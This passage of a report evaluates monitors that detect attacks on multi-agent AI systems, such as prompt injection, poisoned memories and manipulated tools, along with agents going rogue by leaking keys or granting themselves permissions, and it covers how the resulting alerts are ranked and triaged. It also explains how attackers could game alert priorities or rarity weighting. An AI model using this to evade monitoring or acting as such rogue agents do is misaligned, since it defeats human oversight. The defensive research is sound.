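Each sequence then goes through its own autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and approximately rebuilds the input from them. Because the network is trained only on harmless logs, it rebuilds those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The anomaly score is the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version. A third autoencoder combines the compressed forms of both sequences, so it can detect, for example, ordinary text that took an unusually long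 time to produce.

Solomon and colleagues simulated over 2,000 harmless runs for each of seven applications, including a trip planner and a team of estate agents. Each test had 200 logs, half of them anomalous. For the combined detector, the results varied widely by attack:

| Attack | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94.2% | 6.0% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 84.2% | 23.8% |
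| False information in a database | 60.8% | 65.4% |

On the poisoned database, LumiMAS was slightly more likely to flag a harmless log than a malicious one. Across all the tests, which also covered accidental errors and bias, it flagged an average of 76.8% of the logs with problems and 26.7% of the harmless ones. That second rate would give the invented company 26,700 false alerts a day. Solomon and colleagues then had a language model sort the flagged logs, which removed about 60% of the false positives on average. The company would still get more than 10,000 a day.

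The good result on web pages is probably due largely to the choice of attack. The malicious page made agents follow one link after another, which made the task visibly longer, whereas a false bank account adds no steps.

Solomon and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on data in which half the logs were anomalous. When attacks are that common, false alarms do little to lower the precision used in that score. A company that is rarely attacked would need a much stricter threshold, which would catch fewer attacks.

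### Internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Xu and colleagues look for attacks in these numbers instead of in the messages, since a message can look harmless when the reasoning behind it has gone wrong. Their detector, AcMAS, takes the final layer's activations at the last token of each response. It scales them to a standard length and compares them with a profile, the average over responses known to be harmless:

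deviation = 1 − (scaled activations · profile)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The deviation gets smaller as the two lists point more in the same direction. AcMAS flags an agent when its deviation exceeds a threshold, usually 0.12.

The tests used groups of 8 to 80 agents, up to 40% of them compromised through prompt injection, manipulated tool results or false memories. Recall was 92% to 95%, and the false-positive rate was 4% to 7%. This is the best published result among the four detectors, but a 5% false-positive rate would produce 250,000 false alerts a day if the invented company checked each of its 5 million daily messages.

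Those alerts don't all have to go to people. When AcMAS flags a response, it can push the activations back towards the profile and have the model write the response again, which takes about 0.19 seconds. In a test on general-knowledge questions, attacks reduced the group's accuracy from 98.9% to 16.1%, and this correction brought it back to 98.6%. A false alarm then uses a little computing time instead of ten minutes of an analyst's time. Before relying on this, a company would want to know what the correction does to harmless responses that AcMAS flags by mistake.

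The method needs access to the model's internals, so a company can use it on open-weight models that it runs itself but not on models that it reaches only through a provider's service. The profile is also specific to one model and one kind of work. When Xu and colleagues applied a profile built from general-knowledge questions to agents that used tools, AcMAS flagged every harmless case. It still did so after they added 100 harmless examples of tool use to the original 100. With 300 new examples, the false-positive rate fell to 7%.

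| Detector | Agents | Attacks in the test | Malicious share | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelAgent | 3 and 4 | Malicious email, file with hidden code | Case studies only | Not reported | Not reported |
| XG-Guard | Not stated | Changed instructions, misused tools, false memories | Not stated | AUROC only | AUROC only |
| LumiMAS | Seven applications, one of them with 3 agents | Prompt injection, poisoned database | 50% of logs | 61% to 94% | 6% to 65% |
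| AcMAS | 8 to 80 | Prompt injection, manipulated tools, false memories | Up to 40% of agents | 92% to 95% | 4% to 7% |

### StepShield and the timing of alerts

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures when monitors raise alarms as well as how often, because an alert about a false bank account is much less useful after the money has gone. The study covered single coding agents, so its results concern actions such as running commands and writing files, rather than messages between agents.

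The researchers collected 127 patterns of harmful behaviour from security databases, reports of AI failures and their own experience with agents. For each pattern, language models wrote pairs of runs with the same task. In one run the agent did its job, and in the other it went rogue at a chosen step, for example by sending secret keys to an outside server or giving itself extra permissions. The main test had 108 rogue runs and 108 clean ones, based on patterns the researchers had not used during development. Each monitor saw one step at a time, before the agent carried it out, and only its first flag counted.

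The pattern-based guard searched for 847 suspicious text patterns. A second guard enforced 23 kinds of rule, such as a ban on connections to unapproved websites. The judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4.1-mini, followed written instructions and read each step along with a few earlier ones. A hybrid ran the pattern guard first and sent uncertain steps to the judge. Felicia and colleagues also tried o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, as the judge.

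| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Detected runs flagged in time | Share of alerts that are real if 8.1% of runs are rogue | Same share if 1 run in 10,000 is rogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern guard | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | 9% | 1 in 9,000 |
| Rule guard | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% | 8% | 1 in 10,400 |
| Hybrid | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | 13% | 1 in 5,900 |
| GPT-4.1-mini judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | 60% | 1 in 590 |
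| o4-mini judge | 88% | 0.9% | 97% | 90% | 1 in 100 |

A flag is "in time" if it comes at the rogue step or up to three steps later. The pattern guard did this in 23% of the runs it detected, and a monitor that flagged a random step would have done so in 24%. On average, the guard raised its flag five steps before the agent did anything wrong. A rogue run counts as detected even if the monitor flagged a harmless step in it, so the guard's recall of 86.1% greatly overstates its ability to recognise rogue behaviour. Its alerts multiply the odds that a run is rogue by only 1.1 (86.1/77.8), while the GPT-4.1-mini judge's multiply them by 17.

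The judge raised six false alarms in 108 clean runs, so its true false-positive rate for such runs could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 12%. The o4-mini figure is based on a single false alarm and is compatible with anything from about 25 to 5,000 false alerts a day at the invented company.

A larger test, on 639 rogue and 639 clean runs, gave very different results. The GPT-4.1-mini judge had a recall of only 62% and a false-positive rate of 36.4%, while the pattern guard's false-positive rate fell to 18.6%. Felicia and colleagues prefer the smaller test because they had developed the guard's patterns on the same templates as the larger one. That explains why the guard did better on the larger test, but it is less clear why the judge did so much worse. If the larger test is closer to real work, only about 13% of the judge's alerts would point to rogue runs, even when 8.1% of runs are rogue.

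Longer tasks would probably raise the false-alarm rate too. StepShield's runs average 12.7 steps, and a flag on any step marks the whole run. If the judge's false alarms occurred independently at each step, a rate of 5.6% per run would mean about 0.45% per step, and 20% for a session of 50 messages. But these judges are all models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Which base rate to assume

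Felicia and colleagues calculated the judge's precision of 0.60 using a rogue rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue runs among 7,935 they had collected themselves. They consider this rate conservative because other tests had found failure rates between 24% and 82%. But those tests were designed to provoke failures, so they are weak evidence of how often agents go rogue in ordinary work.

At the invented company, one session in 10,000 is rogue. At that rate, the judge would raise about 5,600 false alerts and 9.5 real ones a day. The false alerts alone are 39 times as many as the analysts can review. For at least half of the judge's alerts to be real, at least one session in 18 would have to be rogue.

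A rate of 8.1% may suit a public network like Moltbook, where the highest estimate of malicious content was 7.2%. It may also suit a security exercise with many staged attacks, or a judge that examines only sessions flagged by another detector. For a company's internal agents, one in 10,000 is more realistic and, if anything, too high. The right rate also depends on what the company wants to find. Accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, are probably much more common than attacks, so a monitor that looks for both will have higher precision than one that looks only for attackers.

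### How to test a detector

A company should first run the detector on harmless traffic from its own agents, because results from other systems may not carry over. In the LumiMAS study, a GPT-4o judge used for comparison flagged between 6.4% and 87.2% of harmless logs, depending on the application. The company can choose a threshold on one period's traffic, fix it, and then count false alarms in a later period. If it adjusts the threshold on the same traffic it uses for the final count, the detector will look better than it is.

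The harmless traffic should include cases that resemble attacks, since these may cause most of the false alarms. For the invented company, they might be suppliers that really have changed banks, articles about prompt injection, and coding agents that open command shells for good reasons. To predict its workload, the company should include such cases as often as they occur in real traffic. It can test a larger collection separately to learn what triggers the detector.

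To measure recall, testers can stage attacks on a copy of the system. They should keep some types of attack out of development, for example by tuning the detector on prompt injections and testing it on poisoned memories. StepShield's main test held out particular incidents, but from the same six categories as those used in development. StepShield also tested removing one category at a time from the judge's examples, which barely changed the share of alarms raised in time. That share could fall further for a detector like SentinelAgent, which compares behaviour with a library of attack paths.

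Testers also have to check whether the detector has learned an accidental pattern in the test data. In one part of CatchBench, the detector must identify which of an agent's permissions exceed what its task needs. In one of six data sources, the necessary permission always came first in the list. A rule that kept the first item and flagged the rest found all 510 excess permissions with no false alarms. Zhao and colleagues discovered this flaw in their own data and published it. They also found that failed coding runs tended to be shorter than successful ones, so a detector could do well by measuring length alone.

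A similar accident may have improved AcMAS's results. In a published example of the memory attack, the compromised agent is also told to convince the others of its answer. The detector may be partly responding to that instruction, which would be missing if an attacker had altered only the agent's memory. A test in which honest agents were also told to persuade the others would show whether it is.

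The final report should give false alerts per day at a fixed threshold, recall for each type of attack, and how soon the alerts come. For example, a detector might raise 130 false alerts a day on 100,000 sessions, find 40 of 60 staged prompt injections but only 5 of 30 poisoned memories, and usually send an alert before any payment. A manager can compare these numbers directly with the alert budget, which isn't possible with an AUROC of 0.95.

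### How much harmless traffic a test needs

A run of about 300,000 harmless messages without a false alarm is enough to show that a detector's false-positive rate is below 1 in 100,000. But the detector needs a much lower true rate to have a good chance of passing that test. A detector with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass only 5% of the time (0.99999^300,000), while one with a rate of 1 in a million would pass 74% of the time.

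Measuring the false alarm rate takes more traffic, because the test has to produce enough false alarms for a precise estimate. If it produces *k* of them, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly 1.96/√*k* of the estimate. A margin of 20% therefore requires about 96 false alarms.

| Margin of error | False alarms needed | Harmless messages needed at 1 in 100,000 | Days of the company's traffic |
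|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 1.5 million | 0.3 |
| 20% | 96 | 9.6 million | 2 |
| 10% | 384 | 38 million | 8 |

A detector that judges whole sessions doesn't need as low an alert rate. It can flag one session in 700 and stay within 144 alerts a day. Measuring that rate to within 20% takes about 67,000 sessions, and the company has that many in less than a day.

These figures are based on treating false alarms as independent, which they often aren't. A new tool could set off a thousand false alarms in one morning and none afterwards. The company should spread the test over several weeks that include the end of a month and at least one software update, even if two days would supply enough messages.

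Recorded traffic may also contain real attacks that nobody has noticed. At the invented company's base rate, 9.6 million messages would include about 96 malicious ones. A detector with 95% recall would flag 91 of them along with the 96 harmless messages. A tester who assumed that all the traffic was harmless would calculate a false-positive rate almost twice the true rate. To avoid this error, someone has to check all 187 alerts, which takes about 31 hours at ten minutes each.

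None of the tests described here used anywhere near millions of real messages. StepShield's largest collection has about 100,000 steps, all written by language models, and its main error rates come from 216 runs. LumiMAS used 200 logs per test. CatchBench includes 1,162 recorded runs by working agents, but it studies failures, not attacks. Salesforce, OpenAI and Anthropic have monitored real agents on a far larger scale, but their published accounts don't report recall on a large set of known attacks. A company with 5 million messages a day could collect more harmless test data in an afternoon than these tests used in total.

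## Ranking and merging alerts to fit a daily limit

Most of the detectors tested so far would send the invented company thousands of false alerts a day, but its analysts can review only 144. The company can still use such a detector if it sorts the alerts by risk and analysts work down the list until their time runs out, which makes the order of the alerts more important than their number.

The natural measure is recall within the budget, the share of attacks that analysts reach before they have to stop. If six of the day's ten malicious sessions are among the top 144 alerts, recall is 60%. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, instead counts only false positives against the budget and goes down the list until they exceed the daily limit. For the invented company the two methods hardly differ, because at least 134 of its 144 alerts are false.

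Detectors A and B from the earlier example have the same AUROC but differ in recall within the budget. With 144 reviews a day, analysts would find nine of the day's ten attacks with detector A, but only about one attack a week with detector B. In simulations reported in *Beyond Validity*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) also found that detectors with equal AUROC differed by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they detected. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing ranking methods on a list as long as the analysts' daily caseload and comparing the result with sorting by severity alone.

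Ranking still selects 144 alerts on a day without attacks, when all of them are false. On the day of an outbreak, most of the real alerts may fall below the cut-off. The company therefore also has to watch how many alerts get high scores. It can make better use of its 144 places by merging alerts that can be handled with a single decision.

### Removing duplicates

Many alerts repeat one another almost exactly. In *Carbon Filter*, Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) studied alerts from software that monitors laptops and servers. Their system turns the command that started the program behind each alert into a short code, so that similar commands get similar codes. It then groups alerts with similar codes. This reduced 102 million alerts to 763,000 distinct codes and 16,000 groups, 1,638 of which contained more than half of the alerts.

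The system removed 82% of false alerts and at most 0.1% of malicious ones. That is a large reduction, but one customer received between 38 and 82 million alerts a day, and removing 82% of them would still leave at least 6.8 million.

Removing duplicates fails when an attack closely resembles something harmless. Oliver and colleagues warn that fixed filtering rules can hide attackers whose behavior matches what the rules filter out, so their system compares each new alert with what is normal for its cluster on 28 features. Messages between agents would need a similar check. Two payment requests may differ only in the account number, and software that compares wording would merge the one with the fraudulent account into thousands of legitimate ones. The company could prevent this by never merging an alert about an account that is missing from the purchasing database.

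An older proposal, *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation* (2008), replaces a run of identical alerts with one alert and a counter, like a computer log that reports "last message repeated N times". It also caps the rate of alerts to defend against deliberate floods. Short bursts get through, but the software drops alerts if the flood continues. A counter shows the analyst how many alerts are missing, but the paper acknowledges that some of the dropped alerts could be vital evidence of an attack strategy that nobody has described yet.

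### Grouping alerts about one agent or task

Alerts that look different may come from the same attack. The session with the false bank account might produce one alert about a strange document, another about a new account and a third about a high amount. An analyst who sees them together can judge them faster and better than three analysts who see one each.

*GraphWeaver* (2024) describes a Microsoft system that joins security alerts into incidents when they share evidence, such as a malicious file or a network address. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) describes joining alerts that share chosen properties and occur close together in time, with the goal of forming one group per step of an attack. Alerts from agent fleets can easily be grouped by session identifier, but this saves little work when false alarms are scattered. For example,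 the 50,000 messages flagged by the invented company's first monitor belong to about 39,500 sessions.

Too much merging is also a problem. *GraphWeaver* warns of "black hole" incidents, in which all of an organisation's alerts start to merge indiscriminately. If the invented company merged any two alerts that involved the same tool, nearly every invoice would end up in a single alert, because they involve the purchasing database. Even in a smaller group, an analyst who finds twenty harmless events may close the alert without looking at the twenty-first. The company should show the most suspicious event first and rank the group by that event instead of by the average.

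### Weighting by possible damage

How much attention an alert deserves can depend on the amount at stake as well as the probability that the alert is real. Suppose one alert concerns a €200,000 transfer with a 1% chance of being malicious, and another concerns a €500 transfer with a 20% chance. The expected losses are €2,000 and €100, so analysts should open the less likely alert first.

Some researchers assign such weights to agents in advance. *Recursive Governance* scores 17 simulated agents at a financial firm, from 35.2 for one that coordinates trades to 1.8 for one that retrieves internal data. *STARS* (2026) separates what an agent's skill could do in general from how dangerous a particular use looks, given the user's request and the steps so far. This distinction matters for the payment agent, which can always move money but usually has good reason to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent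 Systems* suggests that automated rules could handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review actions that are irreversible or unfamiliar, or that affect outsiders.

The weights are uncertain. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) scored agents with two formulas, and their rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73. But when the paper sorted the scores into five labels such as "moderate" and "high", the formulas agreed on only 46% of the labels. A company that reviews only "high" alerts could therefore review a different set depending on which formula it uses.

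An attacker who knows a fixed order of priority can also predict which alerts analysts will never read. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, tested this with Suricata, a program that compares network traffic with known attack patterns and gives each type of alert a fixed priority. In their simulation, harmless traffic raised about 92,000 alerts every half hour, 48,100 of them in the top priority class. In one setting, defenders could inspect 1,000 alerts, so those who followed Suricata's order would never get past the top class. They would see no alerts from four of the seven kinds of attack, which raised alerts only in the lower classes.

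Spreading inspections evenly over all types of alert worked considerably better than following the priorities. Tong and colleagues computed a partly random policy by having a simulated attacker and defender adapt to each other, and it did 50% better still. Their attacker knew the defenders' policy and every uninspected alert, which few real attackers would. However, the policy also did better against simpler attackers who spread their attempts evenly or always chose the most damaging attack.

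A simpler protection is to limit how many of the daily reviews each type of alert can use. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) includes such limits in its model of database auditing. The invented company might allow 80 reviews a day for payments, 40 for database access and 24 for everything else. Some high-priority alerts would go unread, but an attacker could no longer count on any type being ignored.

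### Limiting the share of false alerts

Another approach is to decide what share of the alerts analysts see can be false. Statisticians call the expected share the false discovery rate. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) argues that this is often more useful to know than the error rate on each item. The false discovery rate is roughly one minus the precision, so a target of 10% means that about nine alerts in ten should be real.

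The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, starts by comparing each new message with *n* harmless messages that the company has set aside. If *c* of those score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is

*p* = (*c* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

A low p-value means that harmless messages rarely score so high. The procedure sorts the *m* new messages from the lowest p-value to the highest, and finds the largest position *k* at which

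*p* ≤ *αk* / *m*

where *α* is the target share of false alerts. It then flags the first *k* messages. Suppose there are ten messages and the target is 10%, so the limit is 1% at position one, 2% at position two and so on. If the lowest p-values are 0.4%, 1.5% and 20%, the procedure flags two messages. The 1.5% would have been too high at the first position, but the limit becomes more lenient as evidence of several attacks builds up.

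When attacks are rare, the limit can be impossible to meet. With *n* harmless messages set aside, no p-value can be lower than 1/(*n* + 1), however suspicious the message is. Hennhöfer and Preisach give an example with 1,000 harmless messages set aside, 1,000 new ones and a target of 10%. A perfect detector finds all the anomalous messages if there are ten among the new ones, but only 3.1% of them on average if there are five.

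To flag 50 malicious messages out of 5 million at that target, the invented company would need p-values of about one in a million, which require about a million harmless messages for comparison. To flag ten malicious sessions out of 100,000, it would need about 100,000 harmless sessions, or one day's traffic. It can easily collect that many, but it would also need a detector that scores those ten sessions above practically every harmless one, which is harder to get. Without one, the procedure will probably flag nothing, which would still meet any target for false alerts.

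The guarantee also depends on assumptions that agent traffic may break. The harmless messages set aside must resemble current ones, which stops being true when the company changes a model or a tool. Related events can also push false alerts above the target. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in detecting road traffic anomalies with a 5% target, the procedure produced 7.2% false alerts on simulated anomalies and 8.9% on real events. A stricter version stayed below 5% but reduced recall from 76% to 72%. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (2025) shows in simulations that an adversary who can alter some p-values can disrupt the procedure.

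Even when the procedure works, it does not limit the number of alerts. An outbreak could produce thousands of real ones, and the company would still have to rank them.

### A simulated company with ten false positives a day

Canale's November 2026 study is the most detailed comparison of ranking methods under a fixed budget. It simulates a large technology company, modelled on public descriptions of Google's infrastructure. The default version has 200 employees, 343 devices and 166 servers, and produces 415,040 events a day in 35 kinds of log. Canale added 26 types of attack, such as a stolen account, an employee who abuses emergency access, and a service that copies user data. He also added harmless activity that resembles these attacks, such as nightly backups and engineers responding to real emergencies.

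Each main test covered 36 hours, with the first 12 used to learn what was normal. Canale repeated each test in ten simulated versions of the company and measured how many attacks each method found with at most ten false positives a day.

The simplest method checked individual events against 29 fixed patterns, called signatures. Another used baselines of normal behaviour. Fusion methods combined signals from baselines and rules into a risk score for each person, device or service, and graph fusion also passed risk between connected ones. "Tuned" methods made exceptions for rules that harmless activity had triggered during the learning period, much as a security team would.

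| Method | False positives a day | Attacks found in all | Attacks found within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Behaviour baselines | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Tuned rules | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Simple fusion | 290 | 62% | 10% |
| Fusion weighted by rarity | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Tuned fusion weighted by rarity | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| Tuned graph fusion | 19 | 71% | 71% |

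Signatures found the most attacks in this comparison, but analysts limited to ten false positives would have found none of them. Tuned graph fusion found nearly as many attacks, all within that limit.

Much of the improvement came from ordinary rule maintenance. Within the daily alert limit, rules found no attacks before tuning and 52% afterwards. Tuned fusion found 11 to 19 percentage points more than the tuned rules. A company that has never cleaned up its rules should probably do that first.

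These figures slightly overstate how well every method performs, because Canale found each cut-off by looking at which alerts were real, which a working team can't do. He also set the cut-offs on three simulated versions of the company and applied them to the other seven. Tuned graph fusion still found 71% of attacks, but it averaged 10.9 false positives a day and exceeded ten a day in three of the seven.

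### Linking evidence across identities

In the simulation, an attack often leaves traces in several systems under different identifiers. For example, a person might log in from a laptop, receive a temporary credential, open a session on a server and start a program there. Each step may look only slightly odd. Canale's software connects these steps using company records, such as the list of who owns which device.

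In graph fusion, the next step, a signal about one person, device or program adds 40% of its weight to the evidence about everything directly connected with it. Suppose an engineer has a risk score of 0.6, and two programs she has just used each set off a signal that weighs 0.5. Each program adds 0.2 to the evidence about her, and her risk score becomes 1 − (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8), or about 0.74. This is above the alert threshold of 0.7, which her own signals would not have reached.

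To measure what the links contribute, Canale kept the same signals and removed only the spreading of risk. Recall within the budget fell from 81% to 62% for attacks that crossed two or more layers of the company's systems, but only from 66% to 63% for attacks within one layer. This is good evidence that the links themselves help, especially when the evidence of an attack is spread across systems.

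The links also create work, because graph fusion raised alerts about every identity that an attack touched. When Canale collected each identity's alerts from 24 hours into one file, an attack produced 4.3 files on average, compared with 2.2 without the links. Merging the files into incidents would have reduced this number, but he did not do so. Errors in company records also add work. In a separate test of fusion without the graph, removing the list of devices raised false positives by 64%, because a person and their laptop then counted as two suspects.

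Connections through very common resources would recreate the black-hole problem. Canale's software therefore stops risk from spreading through anything with more than 150 connections.

### Weighting signals by how rare they are

The table also shows how much the method of combining signals matters. Weighting by rarity cut the false positives of simple fusion from 290 to 30 a day with no loss of recall. The formula is

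*w* = *s* / (1 + *f*/10)

where *s* is the strength of the signal, *f* is the number of times the rule fires in a day (in this formula it does not stand for the false-positive rate) and *w* is the resulting weight. The software then combines the weights as if they were independent probabilities:

risk = 1 − (1 − *w*₁)(1 − *w*₂)

Suppose the invented company used this formula for its agents. A rule for new bank accounts fires 40 times a day, and one for documents with hidden instructions fires once. Both signals have a strength of 0.8.

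| Signals in one session | Weights | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|
| New account, twice | 0.16 and 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| New account and hidden instruction | 0.16 and 0.73 | 0.77 |

The session with both signals passes the threshold of 0.7. The hidden instruction alone would also pass, because Canale's rules let a single signal raise an alert if it weighs at least 0.5. The session would therefore be on the list without the new account, which only moves it slightly higher. Without a rare signal, a session would need seven of the frequent ones to reach 0.7. Without the weighting, two signals of strength 0.8 would give a risk of 0.96, and the company would get an alert whenever two common events coincided.

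Risk also halves every six hours. When Canale lengthened this half-life from one hour to 24, false positives rose from 9.7 to 120 a day, and recall within the budget fell from 56% to 33%. A short half-life suits quick attacks but would miss a false account number that an agent stores one week and uses the next. Canale suggests a separate detector for slow attacks.

Ranking alerts by rarity can miss attacks when a suspicious event becomes common for innocent reasons. The simulated company normally had few new programs, so a program's first appearance was a useful clue. When employees installed 300 new harmless programs each working day, recall for attacks that used a new malicious program fell from 70% to 5%. If the invented company replaces 50 agents a day, a rule about new agents would fire at least 50 times a day, and a signal of strength 0.8 would have a weight of only 0.13. An attacker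 might also lower a rule's weight before the real attack by triggering the rule many times with harmless messages.

The combined score is not a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1. Canale checked this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a prediction and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. Fusion weighted by rarity scored 0.24, while a forecaster who always answered "50%" would score 0.25. Tuned graph fusion did better, at 0.10. The combined score can help rank alerts, but the company shouldn't multiply it by an amount in euros to estimate expected loss.

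### Larger fleets, new attacks and real logs

Canale then multiplied the number of people and the traffic by ten and kept the budget at ten false positives a day. Within that budget, recall fell from 62% to 32% for one pipeline, which sent severe rule matches straight to analysts and fused the other signals. The software could easily handle the extra events, but each attack was now ranked against ten times as much harmless activity under the same limit.

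The weighting formula may have contributed. A rule that fires once a day in a small company fires about ten times a day in a company ten times as large, which lowers the weight of a signal of strength 0.8 from 0.73 to 0.40, too low to raise an alert alone. The invented company has 5 million messages a day, about 12 times the number of events in Canale's default simulation, so the company would have to choose its own value for the 10 in the formula.

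New types of attack caused an even larger drop. Canale wrote ten of the 26 attack types after tuning the rules. Tuned graph fusion found 97% of attacks of the 16 older types and 30% of the newer ones, while tuned rules found 85% and 22%.

Part of this drop came from missing detectors. Three of the newer attack types copied large amounts of data in ways that appeared in only one log, and no method with a manageable number of alerts detected them. Canale then added baselines for how much data each user or service normally reads at each hour of the day, and these found 29 of the 39 cases without extra false positives. This shows that the gap could be fixed, but because he designed the baselines after seeing what the system had missed, it doesn't show that the system would detect the next new attack.

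Performance on real data was much worse. Canale ran the methods on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, with 1.05 billion events and known attacks by a team of testers. Within the budget, only one alert caught any attacks. It covered 19 of the 169 attack cases and required an additional neural network. The testers' logins looked like millions of legitimate first visits to a computer. Baselines marked about 32,000 first visits a day, the rarity weighting reduced each signal to almost nothing, and there was no other log to confirm which were attacks.

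He also used records of the programs and files on one real computer, taken from a research project of the American defence agency DARPA. Graph fusion detected all three labelled attacks about 140 seconds after they began, but with 109 false positives a day. No method detected any of the attacks when limited to ten false positives a day.

The simulation probably made detection easier in two ways. Every system kept complete logs with matching identifiers, which Canale acknowledges is a best case. Attacks were also very common, at about 35 a day in a company of 200 people. Analysts who opened the ten highest-ranked files each day would have found 46% of the attacks, or about 16, so some files must have covered several attacks. Evidence from two separate attacks may sometimes have accumulated under one person and triggered an alert that neither attack would have triggered alone. That would seldom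 happen in a company with few attacks.

### What may carry over to agents

Canale's logs record logins, programs, network connections and database reads. They contain no conversations between AI agents, so his percentages can't predict how well the same methods would work on agents' messages. (He did test language models as reviewers of the final alerts, which is a separate matter.)

Linking identities suits agents well. In the invoice session, the chain runs from the employee to the coordinator, the payment agent and the bank tool, and weak signals at each step could add up to one strong alert. Salesforce's monitor similarly combines its baselines for the user, the agent and the organisation. But a coordinator that works with hundreds of other agents would exceed Canale's limit of 150 connections, and risk would stop spreading at the agent that links the others. The company could avoid this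 by linking events through the session, which has only a few participants.

The results on real login records are a warning for a company that stores only its agents' messages, because it too would have a single log. In the simulation, removing the logs of running programs and network connections reduced the recall of rarity-weighted fusion from 72% to 28%. Ranking also can't help if the monitor never checks the false bank account against the purchasing database, because there may be no alert to rank.

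## Using language models to sort alerts

The invented company's analysts can open only 144 alerts a day, however well the company ranks them. A language model can read every alert first, close those it classifies as harmless and pass the rest to analysts. This could make the queue much shorter, but if the model closes an alert about a real attack by mistake, analysts will probably never see it.

### What the model reads

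The model needs the same information an analyst would need. Suppose the payment agent is about to pay a new account and the monitor raises an alert. The company's software sends the model the alert, the messages and tool calls behind it, and facts about those involved, such as who requested the payment and whether the supplier has announced a change of bank. Based on the model's verdict, the software closes the alert or adds it to the analysts' queue.

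Canale used this procedure in his simulated technology company. Each request contained up to 25 events and facts such as an employee's role, usual hours and whether they were on call. The model answered "malicious", "benign" or "needs review", gave a confidence between 0 and 1, listed the events it relied on and wrote a short summary. The software closed an alert if the answer was "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7.

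When Canale left out the facts about people and devices, the smaller of his two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, kept 21% of attacks in the queue instead of 30%, with the same number of false positives. Neither model cited events that were missing from the evidence, so their mistakes came from misjudging real events. Text written by an attacker can also mislead a model.

### One reading, an investigation or a team

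Having a language model read the alert once takes the least computation. The model can also work as an agent that searches logs and company records before deciding, or several agents can divide the work and check one another.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) compared all three. The researchers collected several thousand investigations from companies' security centres, covering unusual logins, file access, new user accounts and similar events, and treated the analysts' decisions as the correct answers. In the CORTEX system, one agent decides which checks an alert needs, other agents carry them out using written criteria, and a final agent combines the results. One criterion flags two logins more than 500 miles apart if nobody could have made the journey in time. If any check finds a reason to escalate, the alert goes to an analyst.

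| | One reading | One agent with tools | CORTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score for alerts that needed action | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| False-positive rate | 29.8% | 24.9% | 14.2% |
| Tool calls per alert | 0 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Tokens per alert | 2,100 | 4,152 | 23,600 |
| Median time per alert | 28 seconds | 45 seconds | 152 seconds |

CORTEX did best, but it used nearly six times as many tokens as the single agent. Some of the improvement may come from the written criteria rather than the use of multiple agents. It is also hard to tell how many attacks each method missed, because the comparison includes no separate figure for recall. Wei and colleagues also define the false-positive rate in terms of alerts the system judged harmless, where missed attacks would normally appear.

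In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded computer and network logs and gave five methods the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. All five methods used GPT-4.1 and could search the logs. The simplest searched up to three times before deciding, and missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The other four were more elaborate and missed more, up to 70.2%. One took a majority vote of three investigations, and two had the model review its own decision.

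The models often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong, though it may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. One method, which chose each search after seeing the last result, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, but 30.3% when at least one search found something. Self-review introduced more errors than it fixed. In one method it corrected 16 decisions and made 79 correct ones wrong, and in the other it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

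Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a team of agents designed to avoid these errors. One agent investigates and proposes a verdict. Another looks for flaws in it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third makes the decision or asks for more evidence. The agents' instructions require stronger evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it. AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It sent 230 alerts to analysts (18.4% of the total), and 12 of these were false alarms.

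Teamwork does not seem to explain the higher recall. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, AIDA's investigating agent found 50 when it worked alone, as many as the full team. Adding the other agents reduced false alarms from five to one but used more than five times as many tokens. Better instructions and a clearer record of the evidence may matter more than the number of agents.

The main test also had an unintended shortcut, because two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that escalated only those two rules' alerts would have outperformed AIDA, missing 2.2% of attack alerts and raising no false alarms. The test is therefore weak evidence of how AIDA would handle cases like a supplier's new bank account, where the same rule produces both real and false alerts. AIDA also did well on a second set of logs with more varied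 attacks, finding 19 of 20 attack alerts and raising two false alarms.

### How many attacks the model closes

Canale's simulation included more harmless activity that resembled attacks. In one two-day test, software that combined signals and weighted them by rarity detected 39 of 73 attacks and raised 32.7 false positives a day. He then compared several ways to have a model sort those alerts.

| Method | False positives a day | Detected attacks left with no alert | Cost for two days |
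|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | 0 of 39 | None |
| Flash-Lite, one reading | 2.7 | 17 of 39 | $0.20 |
| Flash-Lite, with limits on closing | 7.3 | 11 of 39 | $0.14 |
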